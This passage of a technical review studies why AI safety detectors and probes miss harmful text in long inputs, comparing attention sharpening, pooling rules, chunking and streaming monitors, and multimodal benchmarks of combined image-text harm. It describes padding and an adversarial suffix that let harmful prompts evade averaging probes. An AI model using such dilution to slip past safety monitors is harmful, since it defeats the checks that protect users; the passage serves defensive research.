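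Researchers had already found heads with a similar function in general language models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. They counted how often each head put its greatest weight on the token the model was copying into its answer. Only 3% to 6% of heads did this for more than a tenth of the hidden sentence. When they disabled the 50 strongest heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the task fell below 50%, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less.

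This method can't be applied directly to a detector, because a detector outputs a verdict instead of copying text. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the method can also miss heads that retrieve by meaning. Selectivity avoids both problems, but it shows only where a head attends, not whether the detector's verdict depends on that head.

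Wu's group found that chat models and long-context models kept nearly the same retrieval heads as their base models. Chen and colleagues made the same comparison for detectors by running each one and its base model on identical inputs. At 32,768 words, the two models' rankings of heads by attention to the harmful passage correlated at between 0.75 and 0.96. But the detectors' attention to the passage was concentrated in fewer heads. In LlamaGuard3, the top 5% of heads accounted for 34% of the attention to the passage, compared with 20% in the base model. Each of these heads gave the passage 9.4% of its attention weight on average, up from 1.8%.

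Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training strengthens existing heads rather than moving the job to different ones. The overlap among the top-ranked heads supports this less strongly than the correlations do. They report a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both models' top lists divided by the number on either list) of 0.09 to 0.47, so in some pairs most of the top heads changed. Safety training seems to leave the overall order of the heads roughly intact while changing which few matter most.

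### Changing what the model attends to

An intervention is better evidence of cause than a correlation. In their first one, Chen and colleagues took harmful inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words and changed how much of the text was visible to the detector:

| Visible text | Unsafe recall |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 47.8% |
| Only the harmful passage | 70.2% |
| The same amount of random filler | 24.0% |

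Both partial views are equally short, so the gain in the second row comes from removing the filler around the harmful passage rather than from shortening the text. In the third row, the detectors returned "unsafe" for nearly a quarter of inputs even though no harmful text was in view. These may be false alarms, or other tokens may have picked up information from the passage before it was hidden. Either way, some of the 47.8% probably depends little on the last token's attention to the passage. The detectors also missed 30% of passages with no filler in view, so dilution doesn't explain every miss on long texts.

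The second intervention left the whole text visible and changed only the selective heads. The researchers multiplied the last token's attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8 in those heads, then rescaled the weights so they added up to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The same change to an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

The steady increase is good evidence that these heads contribute to the verdict. The comparison with random heads is less decisive, because a typical random head gives the passage so little weight that eight times as much is still very little. The largest gain, 6.4 points, is less than a third of what the detectors gained from seeing the passage alone. Either the selective heads carry only part of the information, or increasing their attention at the last token comes too late to undo dilution elsewhere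 in the network. The study doesn't report an experiment like Wu's, which disabled the heads and measured the damage. Such an experiment would show how much a detector depends on them.

### Sharpening attention with a lower temperature

Multiplying attention to the harmful passage requires knowing where the passage is, which means having already detected it. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted the idea into attention-head sharpening, which doesn't require the passage's location. The method divides a head's scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below one increases the differences between scores, so tokens that already had high scores get more of the weight.

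In the worked example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the score advantage from 2 to 4. At 32,000 tokens, this raises the weight on the harmful passage from 1.1% to 7.9%, which is close to the effect of multiplying the attention by eight. This is still far below the 65% it had at 250 tokens. Restoring the weight to 65% would take a temperature of about 0.28.

Sharpening increases attention to whatever already scores high, whether or not it is harmful. *Attention Slipping* (2025) earlier proposed lowering the temperature to defend AI assistants against disguised harmful requests, but notes that attention may then concentrate on the disguise instead of the request. An assistant would then give a harmless answer to the wrong question, but a detector would miss the harm. Chen and colleagues sharpen only the selective heads, partly to avoid sending even more weight to attention sinks.

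Twelve combinations of temperature and number of heads were tested. Without sharpening attention, the six detectors' mean F1 for harmful texts was 40.2 at 32,768 words. The best setting, a temperature of 0.5 in the top 10% of heads, raised it to 56.2. A temperature of 0.1 in the same heads raised it to 48.6, but at 256 words this setting did worse than no sharpening (79.0 against 82.7). Too low a temperature puts nearly all of a head's weight on one or two tokens, which may not be enough to recognise a harmful passage.

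The full method chooses the setting by length, separately for prompts and responses. It first runs the detector normally, keeps any "unsafe" verdict, and applies sharpening only to the remaining texts. On test texts not used to choose the settings, F1 rose from 64.9 to 76.4 and the false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. The method used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single run. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with detectors available only through a company's interface. Splitting the text into chunks gave a larger gain but required more computation.

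Across five tests, the average improvement was 12.6 points, but it varied widely by detector: about 28 and 27 points for the two Nemotron detectors, 11 for LlamaGuard3, 6 for YuFeng-XGuard and under 2 for the other two. Of the six, the Nemotron detectors also gave unreadable verdicts most often on the longest texts. On two of the tests, the false-positive rate fell, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. Sharpening never overturns an "unsafe" verdict, so it shouldn't be able to lower that rate. The likely explanation is that unreadable verdicts count as errors, and sharpening made some of those on harmless texts readable. Part of the improvement may therefore come from following the output format better rather than from finding more harm.

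A fixed temperature also has to be retuned for each input length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests multiplying every score by c·log n instead, where c is a constant. In the simple model, each harmful token then counts for n^(c·d) rather than e^d. If c·d is at least 1, the harmful tokens' weight grows at least as fast as the number of benign ones. The study used this scaling to find documents in large collections, so whether it helps detect harm is unknown.

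### Where the harm signal is lost

Dilution could weaken the harm signal at the harmful tokens, or it could leave that signal intact and weaken only its effect on the verdict. In most language models, a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so benign text added after the harmful passage can't weaken the signal there. For example, adding twenty paragraphs to the end of the flat guide can't change the hidden states of the gas instructions. Any fall in the score must happen later, when the model or the detector combines information from the whole text. Benign text placed before the passage can change the passage's hidden states.

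Researchers can check for the signal with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) applied probes token by token to a longer prompt about employment scams, and the high scores clustered on the manipulative phrases and scam-related words. The paper illustrates this on selected prompts and does not measure how often it works.

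Dilution can also occur without attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested Falcon-Mamba, which passes information through a running state instead of attention heads. Their probe averaged its harm score over all the tokens in a prompt. As they added benign sentences to harmful requests, the score fell from 7.86 to −3.8. At the original threshold, the probe caught 81% of the requests after four added sentences and 6% after eight.

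The average then levelled off, because it can't fall below the average score of the added sentences. It stayed far above the −23.7 of ordinary benign prompts, and with a threshold of about −18 the probe caught every request even after 256 added sentences. But if the same sentences score just as high after a benign prompt, the lower threshold would also flag padded benign prompts.

The clearest evidence that diluted harmful text remains detectable in a model's hidden states comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, placed in very long prompts full of source code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.1% of these requests, and one that used softmax weights, like an attention head, missed 87.9%. Two versions that relied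 on the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches missed 1.7% and 3.0%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of harmless long prompts. All four probes used hidden states from the same model, so the information was available to each of them, and the first two lost it when they combined the tokens.

Softmax weighting can still work on long prompts, however. When Kramár and colleagues trained the same kind of attention probe on long prompts as well, it missed only 1.3%. The probe had probably learned to give harmful tokens a much larger score advantage, which short prompts had never required.

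## Scoring the parts and combining the scores

The four Gemini probes all used the same hidden states, so much of the difference between missing 99% of attacks and missing 2% came from how each probe combined its token scores. Any detector that scores a text in parts needs a pooling rule to combine the scores, whether the parts are tokens, paragraphs or 500-word segments.

### Four pooling rules

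Suppose a detector scores the flat guide one paragraph at a time. The gas paragraph gets 0.95 and each of the other nineteen gets 0.05. Here is how four rules combine n scores, s₁ to sₙ, for twenty harmless paragraphs, for the guide, and for the guide with twenty more harmless paragraphs:

| Rule | Formula | 20 harmless | Guide | Guide + 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
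| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ) | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, τ = 1 | Σ sᵢ·exp(τsᵢ) / Σ exp(τsᵢ) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, τ = 10 | the same | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The softmax-weighted mean gives higher-scoring parts more weight, and τ (tau) sets how much more. At τ = 0 the result is the ordinary mean, and as τ grows it approaches the highest part score.

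At a threshold of 0.5, the guide passes if the scores are averaged, but noisy-or flags it. Noisy-or also flags a text of twenty harmless paragraphs that each score 0.05, and fourteen would be enough. It gives the probability that at least one part is harmful, provided that each score is a true probability and the parts are independent. If each of the twenty paragraphs really had a 5% chance of being harmful, the text would have a 64% chance of containing a harmful one. But a paragraph about radiators has a far smaller chance than 5%, and a detector's low scores are rarely accurate enough to reflect that. For a text of 1,000 harmless tokens to stay below 0.5 under noisy-or, each token would have to score below about 0.0007.

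The maximum and noisy-or are monotone under addition. A new part can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. In noisy-or, a new part multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, and because the score is one minus that product, the score can't fall. Both kinds of mean violate the condition because they fall whenever a new part scores below the current pooled score.

This guarantee covers only the pooling step and holds only if the scores of the existing parts stay the same. They do if the detector judges each paragraph separately. If it scores tokens in context, text placed before a harmful passage can change the passage's scores, so a detector that takes the maximum could still miss the passage.

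### Learning from one label for the whole text

To score parts, a detector has to learn which parts are harmful, but most datasets have only one label per text. Multiple-instance learning is a way to train on such labels. It treats each text as a "bag" of parts, called "instances", and assumes that the training data follows the any-harm rule, so a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is.

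A "harmless" label gives much more information than a "harmful" one. If a twenty-paragraph text is labeled "harmless", every paragraph is harmless, but if it is labeled "harmful", at least one paragraph is harmful and we can't tell from the label which.

The pooling rule determines which paragraphs' scores the training changes. Suppose the flat guide is labelled "harmful". With the mean, training pushes all twenty scores up equally, including those for radiators and drains. With the maximum, it pushes up only the highest score, which early in training could belong to the paragraph about drains. That mistake lasts until the detector has been trained on enough harmless texts about drains. Noisy-or pushes each paragraph's logit up in proportion to its current score, so the highest-scoring paragraph gets the largest push, but the others still get some.

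In *ToxCCIn*, Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) applied the maximum to online comments, assuming that "a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic span" (a span is a stretch of words). Their detector scores every token and uses the highest score as the score for the whole post. It learned from labels on whole posts and, for some posts, labels on individual spans. Training on posts without span labels was multiple-instance learning.

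The version based on BERT, a small language model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 on a test set of comments. The same model with a single score for the whole comment reached 0.81. The difference can't be attributed to max pooling alone, because the 0.89 version also trained on span labels. A third version used max pooling but trained only on span labels, and it also scored 0.81.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when a post is toxic through sarcasm or metaphor, since it may contain no toxic span. In the dataset that supplied their span labels, annotators marked no span in 528 of 10,000 toxic posts because they judged those posts toxic only as a whole. These posts contradict the use of the maximum, which makes a post exactly as toxic as its most toxic part, but they don't strictly contradict the assumption, which allows a post to be more toxic than any of its parts.

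Another weakness of the maximum is that one badly scored token can cause a false positive. The detector flagged one harmless comment because it gave "nt", a fragment of the misspelling "magnificient", a toxicity of 0.979. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the fragment scored so high because it often appears in words like "ignorant" and "arrogant". Taking the mean over the comment would have diluted this error, but it also dilutes real harm.

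A token's score also depends on the rest of the text. In a comment about a suspect identified as a "brown" man, the word "brown" scored 0.527. When the researchers replaced "suspect" with "scammer", the score for "brown" rose to 0.972, and with "mom" it fell to 0.141. Taking the maximum of such scores is therefore only partly compositional.

### A pool weighted by harm

Bosco and Srinivasan proposed the softmax-weighted mean as a defence against dilution. Their probe for Falcon-Mamba originally averaged its harm score over all the tokens in a prompt, so adding benign sentences lowered the result. They replaced the average with a "harm-weighted pool", in which each token's weight depends on its harm score. The scores are logits, so they can fall outside the range 0 to 1. The pooled score stayed at 57, far above the threshold of 6, as they added up to 256 benign sentences.

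They call this pool "dilution-invariant by construction", but the formula doesn't guarantee that. With τ = 1, a token that scores 8 has e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a token that scores 4. So 55 tokens at 4 together weigh about as much as one at 8, and the pooled score is about 6. With more tokens at 4, the score drops below the threshold.

If a single token scores 8, lowering the pooled score to 6 takes about 40 padding tokens that score 5, 55 that score 4, 990 that score 0, or 33,000 that score −4. Padding that looks slightly suspicious therefore lowers the pooled score more per token than padding that looks completely innocent, whereas an ordinary mean would fall more with the innocent padding.

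The softmax-weighted mean can also violate monotonicity under substitution. In this example, replacing a token that scores −4 with one that scores 4 lowers the pooled score, because the new token gets more weight than the old one but still scores below the pooled score. In general, slightly raising a part's score lowers the pooled score if that part is more than 1/τ below it.

The scores in the experiment were much further apart than 8 and 4. If a single token scores 57, lowering the pooled score to 6 with τ = 1 would take at least 10²⁴ tokens of padding, more than any model could process. With τ = 0.1, about 2,300 tokens at −4 would be enough. The pool's resistance to padding therefore depends on both τ and how far the harmful tokens score above the padding.

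The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the detector. They searched for a suffix that would lower the average harm score and found one that took the median from 7.8 to −7.7. The averaging probe had caught every prompt without the suffix, but with the suffix it caught none at the original threshold. The harm-weighted pool still caught them all. A second search, aimed at the harm-weighted pool, had not evaded it after 200 rounds.

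The maximum caught every prompt with the first suffix too, and so did the ordinary mean after the researchers reset its threshold to allow 1% false positives. Against dilution alone, the maximum is at least as good as the harm-weighted pool, because padding that scores below the highest token doesn't change the maximum. The researchers, however, say the pool's advantage over the maximum is its graded resistance to dilution.

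### Between the mean and the maximum

The mean is sometimes a good choice. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compared ways of summarising the hidden states of a Mamba model, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The mean over all tokens separated the two groups well, while the first or last token alone barely separated them. Evidence of harm was spread throughout these prompts, so averaging removed noise without adding much irrelevant material.

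When a long prompt contains a short harmful request, averaging the token scores misses the request, and taking the maximum tends to raise false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tested both methods on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with thresholds they had set using other, mostly much shorter prompts. Some of their probes have several "heads", each of which scores tokens in its own way. With max pooling, these probes add up the highest score from each head.

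| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Softmax weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum per head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum per head, with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum per head, trained with softmax weights | 0.0% | 44.0% |

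In Kramár and colleagues' results, softmax weighting flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, although they write that it flags too much on long inputs. The probes that took a maximum over single tokens did flag too much, probably because a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives 900,000 chances for a harmless token to score high. Some of these probes varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

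The best compromise in the table averages scores over short stretches and takes the highest average. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had used a simpler version to find requests about biological weapons. At each token, its moving average is half the new token's score plus half the previous average, and the prompt's score is the highest value of that average. If all other tokens score 0, one token scoring 1 gives the prompt 0.5, two in a row give 0.75, and four give 0.94, so a single misread token can't produce a score near 1 on its own.

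Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with a mean and switched to the moving average only for testing. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which used about 0.6% of the main model's computation. With the moving average, its performance was between that of separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% of the main model's computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested different window sizes for averaging token scores and found that attacks succeeded least often at around 16 tokens and more often with much shorter or longer windows. Padding before or after a harmful passage can't lower the highest window average, as long as the token scores stay the same. But harmless words inserted between the harmful ones can lower it, so rules that use the highest window average are monotone only for additions at the two ends.

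### Judging a long text piece by piece

Any detector can be used this way, including one that returns only a verdict on a whole text. Chen and colleagues call the method chunked detection. The detector judges consecutive pieces of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words separately, and the any-harm rule combines the verdicts. The flat guide's gas instructions make up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text, but about 20% of a 512-word piece that contains all of them.

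Splitting 32,768-word texts into 256-word pieces raised the six detectors' mean F1 for harmful texts from 40.2 to 78.1. Piece size made little difference, with all four sizes scoring between 76 and 78. On 256-word texts, which had little dilution to undo, every piece size did slightly worse than running the detector once on the whole text.

Chen and colleagues therefore route each text to a suitable setting, as they did for attention sharpening. The routing can also skip chunking. On five tests, the mean score was 61.8 without chunking, 82.2 with the best single setting for each detector and 83.6 with full routing, so nearly all of the gain came from chunking.

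The gain varied enormously between detectors:

| Detector | F1 on the padded texts, before | After | Average change over five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 53.8 | 82.8 | +40.0 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 48.4 | 79.6 | +40.0 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | +26.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 84.4 | +22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 80.3 | 85.2 | +1.8 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.8 | −0.1 |

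PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard had the least to gain, since they already had the highest scores. On the two tests of long responses, Qwen3Guard's scores didn't change, and PolyGuard's fell by 0.5 and 2.2 points. PolyGuard also wrongly flags about a third of the harmless texts in *LongGuard* at 256 words, so running it on many short pieces is risky.

Some of the large gains overstate how much more harm the detectors found. Two of the five tests contain only harmful texts, so a detector that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. With chunking, all six detectors scored 100% on one of these tests, which fills the prompt with many examples of harmful conversations before the real request. YuFeng-XGuard had scored 10.6% without chunking, mainly because 88.1% of its outputs were unreadable, so much of its gain came from answering in the right format once the inputs were shorter.

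Chunking also worked with other kinds of filler. It raised the mean F1 by 24.0 points in chatbot conversations, 16.7 in Chinese text and 12.1 in computer code, where F1 was highest before chunking.

### More pieces, more false alarms

Under the any-harm rule, false positives accumulate along with correct detections. If a detector wrongly flags each harmless piece with probability f, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless text of n pieces with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1%, this probability is 10% for ten pieces and 72% for 128, the number of 256-word pieces in a text of 32,768 words. Keeping it at 5% for 128 pieces would require f = 0.04%.

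In real texts, false alarms on different pieces are not independent. For example, a detector that is too sensitive to medical language may flag half the pieces of a medical article and none of an article about cricket. The false alarms then fall on fewer texts, so the false-alarm rate for whole texts is lower than the formula gives.

In *LongGuard*, routed chunking raised the false-positive rate on the padded texts from 16.9% to 29.4%. The increase would probably be larger in ordinary use, because most chunks of the padded texts were pre-screened Wikipedia filler, which is less likely than ordinary text to cause a false alarm.

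Chunking wrongly flagged more harmless texts, but precision fell only from 82.4% to 80.3% because 58% of the texts in the test were harmful. These figures imply that unsafe recall rose from roughly 53% to 84%. If only 100 of 10,000 texts were harmful, chunking would catch about 30 more of them and wrongly flag over 1,200 more of the harmless ones.

One remedy is to raise the threshold for texts with more pieces, as for the long emails in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. Another is to require two flagged pieces instead of one. In the example with 128 independent pieces, this lowers the false-positive rate from 72% to 37%, but the detector would then usually miss the flat guide, which has only one harmful paragraph.

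A second detector can also check doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues sent the prompts on which their probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. If a text is split into chunks, the stronger detector could recheck only the flagged ones, which would take little extra compute if most chunks are clean.

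### Harm that crosses a boundary

Dividing a text at fixed intervals can split a harmful passage in two. If the 100-word gas paragraph starts at a random point in a text divided into 128-word pieces, it has a 77% chance of crossing a boundary. With 512-word pieces, the chance is 19%. One of the two fragments always has at least 50 words, which may be enough for the detector to flag it, but a fragment that names the cleaning products without explaining how to combine them could look like a shopping list.

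Overlapping pieces avoid most of these splits. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) moves a window along the text in fixed steps, or strides, judges each window and flags the text if any window is unsafe. With a window of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 2,048, every passage of up to 2,048 tokens fits entirely in at least one window. In general, the longest passage that is sure to fit is about the window length minus the stride.

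Overlapping windows require more computation. A 10,000-token text needs four such windows, compared with three pieces without overlap, and much longer texts need nearly twice as many windows as they would pieces without overlap. A shorter stride protects longer passages but requires more computation. *HaloGuard 1.0* contrasts this approach with truncation, in which a detector processes only the part of a long input that fits in its window and leaves harmful text elsewhere unchecked.

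No amount of overlap between windows helps if the relevant parts are further apart than the length of a window, or if the parts are harmful only in combination and each window looks harmless.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

AI assistants usually display an answer as they generate it. A detector that waits for the full answer either delays the display or lets the user read harmful text before removing it. Streaming detectors avoid this by producing a new score after every token.

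*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) shows how a detector can score an answer at every token without much compute. The earlier version generated its label as text, and repeating that step after every token would have taken a lot of compute. The new version adds a small layer that converts the hidden state at each token into a probability that the answer so far is unsafe. Because the model reads from left to right, one pass over a complete answer gives this probability at every token.

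If a system stops an answer the first time its score crosses the threshold, it is in effect taking the maximum score over all prefixes, so later harmless text can't reverse the verdict. *HaloGuard 2.0* counts an answer as unsafe if it first refuses and then complies. If the scores were averaged over prefixes instead, a long opening refusal would dilute the high scores that came after it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains its detector to score an answer by the highest token score so far, because a system can't take back a decision to stop. If the tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, this running maximum is 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. But a running maximum trains the detector through only one token at a time, which can make learning unstable, so the researchers gradually moved from training on each token's own score to training on the running maximum. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later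 got better results by averaging scores over a sliding window and using softmax weights in training, which let the detector learn from many tokens at once.

Stopping at the first high score also increases false positives, for the same reason that chunking does. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues applied ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on complete answers, to unfinished ones. Its false-positive rate rose from 3.1% to 9.3%, while its recall on unsafe answers barely changed, from 96.0% to 96.5%. Part of the increase may be because the classifier wasn't trained on unfinished text.

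Their own detector, the Streaming Content Monitor, learned from labels on individual tokens. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in each answer. The researchers then labelled the content words in those sentences, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful, and everything else as harmless. Even in harmful answers to harmful prompts, only 46% of sentences and 33% of words were labelled harmful, so these answers are also mixed inputs.

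The detector also learned to score whole answers during training. A penalty discouraged it from scoring an answer as harmful while scoring all of the answer's tokens as harmless. If h is the answer's score and m is the highest token score, the penalty is −log(1 − h + h·m). This is about 1.27 when h = 0.9 and m = 0.2, but only 0.02 when h = 0.2 and m = 0.9. The penalty therefore hardly discourages the detector from scoring a token as harmful in an answer it scores as harmless, and the detector has to learn to avoid this from the token labels.

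In use, the monitor stops an answer after it has detected k harmful tokens. Setting k = 1 is equivalent to taking the maximum of the token scores, and a higher k causes fewer false alarms but more misses. Li and colleagues report a macro-F1 above 0.95 after the monitor had processed an average of 18% of each answer.

A fixed k still makes false alarms more likely on long answers, because the count of marked tokens never goes down. Suppose the monitor independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly marking each harmless token, and that k = 5. It would stop about 0.4% of harmless 1,000-token answers, but 56% of harmless 5,000-token answers.

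Streaming doesn't prevent dilution either, because each token's score can depend on all the text before it. In *LongGuard*, the strict streaming version of Qwen3Guard caught 84.6% of harmful texts at 256 words and 18.4% at 32,768 words, the longest setting. The non-streaming version caught 33.5% at that length.

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's hidden states just after the first token of an answer to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful. It combines several layers at that one position, so it doesn't pool over tokens. On five sets of prompts and two models, its F1 was between 64 and 83, the best of the methods tested in nine of ten cases. When the researchers trained it on one set and tested it on the other four, the average F1 was between 42 and 72. A prediction this early can't take account of anything later in the answer, such as a harmful passage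 in the eleventh of twenty paragraphs that the model had shown no sign of writing when it began.

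## When the whole is more or less harmful than its parts

Pooling rules work when the harm lies in one part and remains when the parts are combined. Otherwise, the any-harm rule misses inputs that are harmful only as a whole and flags inputs whose harmful parts are harmless in context.

Benign parts can combine into something harmful, like the photo of a house and the question about the quietest way in. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a photo of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like", which together suggest that somebody is thinking about suicide. Context can also make a harmful-looking part acceptable. For example, a woman might post that a man on the bus shouted a slur at her neighbour, repeat the slur, and say nobody should have to hear it. The any-harm rule misjudges both posts, passing the rooftop post and flagging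 the bus post.

### A test for interaction

To find out whether a detector judges a combination or just its parts, an experimenter can predict the verdict on the whole from the verdicts on the parts, then check whether the combination adds anything. Two images and two captions are enough for a simple version. Suppose a detector gives these logits, where a positive number means "unsafe":

| | "What a view" | "I've always wondered what falling feels like" |
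| --- | --- | --- |
| Photo from a skydiving plane | −4 | −3 |
| Photo from a rooftop | −3 | 2 |

With the neutral caption, swapping the plane for the rooftop adds 1. With the plane, swapping the caption also adds 1. If these effects simply added up, the rooftop photo with the caption about falling would score −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, and the detector would pass it. It actually scores 2, so the interaction is 4:

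interaction = s(rooftop, falling) − s(rooftop, view) − s(plane, falling) + s(plane, view).

For the bus post, the interaction should be negative. Suppose a neutral remark scores −4 with or without a sentence of condemnation, the slur scores 3 without the condemnation, and the slur scores −2 with it. If the effects of the slur and the condemnation simply added, the slur with the condemnation would score 3, so the interaction is −2 − 3 = −5.

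An interaction doesn't prove that the detector's score reflects how the parts relate, partly because the interaction depends on the scale. Logits of −4, −2, −2 and 0 have no interaction, but a sigmoid turns them into scores of 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which have an interaction of 0.28. The any-harm rule also produces an interaction, although it ignores how the parts relate. If a harmful part counts as 1 and a benign part as 0, two harmful parts together score 1 rather than 2, so the interaction is −1.

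*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) requires the joint risk of an image and a text to differ from the sum of their separate risks. This condition works when both parts are low-risk, but two harmful parts can also meet it under the any-harm rule. A stricter test is to find the fixed rule, of any form, that best predicts the joint verdicts from the part verdicts, and then examine the cases it gets wrong.

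### How people rate the combinations

VLSU, from researchers at Apple, provides human judgments for this test on 8,187 pairs of a real image and a text. One researcher rated each image alone, and usually three trained annotators rated the text alone and the pair together. Each rating was safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline material mentions a harmful subject without promoting harm, and an assistant should answer it helpfully. An example is a question about why Ku Klux Klan members wear white robes.

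In VLSU, the image, the text and the pair each receive one of three safety ratings, and 17 of the 27 possible combinations occur. Some unsafe images become acceptable when paired with a harmless question, but every pair with unsafe text was rated unsafe.

Here is roughly how the ratings of the parts relate to the rating of the pair. The percentages weight each combination by the number of comparisons between annotators that Palaskar and colleagues list for it, which is only roughly proportional to the number of pairs:

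| Image alone | Text alone | Pair safe | Pair borderline | Pair unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Borderline | Safe | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| Safe | Borderline | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Borderline | Borderline | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| Unsafe | Borderline | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Any | Unsafe | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A rule that always predicts the most common outcome in each row would be right about 95% of the time. Taking the worse of the two part ratings, which extends the any-harm rule to three levels, would be right about 84% of the time. The whole difference comes from unsafe images paired with safe or borderline text. People usually rate those pairs borderline, because asking what is going on in a disturbing photo isn't a harmful request.

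So a fixed rule can reproduce most of these human judgments if it treats images and texts differently and somebody has rated the parts correctly. The researchers chose the mix of combinations, so this result doesn't show that interactions are rare in real use.

Probably only about 40 of the dataset's 8,187 pairs are unsafe even though both parts are safe. People don't find these pairs especially confusing. Two annotators agreed on the joint rating for 82.5% of them, compared with 64.5% of pairs with a safe image and an unsafe text. Agreement was lowest, at 54.1%, when two borderline parts made an unsafe pair.

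### Where models go wrong

Palaskar and colleagues tested 17 models released between 2023 and 2025. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% when only the pair was unsafe. With about 40 such pairs, the margin of error for a single model is around 15 percentage points, but the drop is much larger and appeared in all five models for which they report results broken down this way.

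Models also tended to be too strict when one part was unsafe and the pair was only borderline. Their judgments somewhat resembled those of the any-harm rule, since they missed harm that existed only in the combination and flagged unsafe images in educational questions.

On the simpler task of separating unsafe pairs from all others, the best model had an F1 of 74.6, compared with 91 for individual annotators. The human score is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority vote used as the correct answer. Several of the same models had scored above 95 on older benchmarks of images and text, most of which cover only one or two combinations.

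All six models that Palaskar and colleagues compared on images alone, texts alone and image-text pairs were least accurate on the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 72.2% of images, 80.6% of texts and 65.4% of pairs correctly. Palaskar and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that models can't combine the parts. The gap is weak evidence for that, because a pair gives a model two chances to make a mistake. If its errors on images and texts were independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would get both parts right only 58% of the time. Five of the six models did better on pairs than this calculation predicts, while GPT-4o did worse, with 51% rather than the predicted 57%.

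In 34% of wrong joint verdicts, the model had rated both parts correctly when it judged them separately. For a model with 65% accuracy on pairs, the highest in this comparison, that would be about 12% of all pairs. The row-by-row rule above fails on only about 5% of pairs, so it would have given the right joint verdict in many of these cases.

The other 66% of errors involve at least one misjudged part. Borderline texts were a particular problem. GPT-4o rated only about 20% of them correctly in most combinations, even without an image. Telling models to analyse the image, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's three-level F1 from 45.8 to 54.4, but changed the two Gemini models' scores by at most about a point.

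Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HoliSafe*, looked at how assistants respond rather than how they classify. These are the percentages of harmful pairs that three models went along with, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

| Model | Both parts unsafe | Only text unsafe | Only image unsafe | Neither part unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.9 | 8.3 | 41.1 | 28.8 |
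| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.1 | 34.9 | 64.9 | 79.0 |

Harmful words triggered far more refusals than harmful images. The exact rates depend on the judge. GPT-4o's average refusal rate across the four kinds of harmful pair was 28.5% with Claude as the judge and 42.4% with GPT-4o as the judge.

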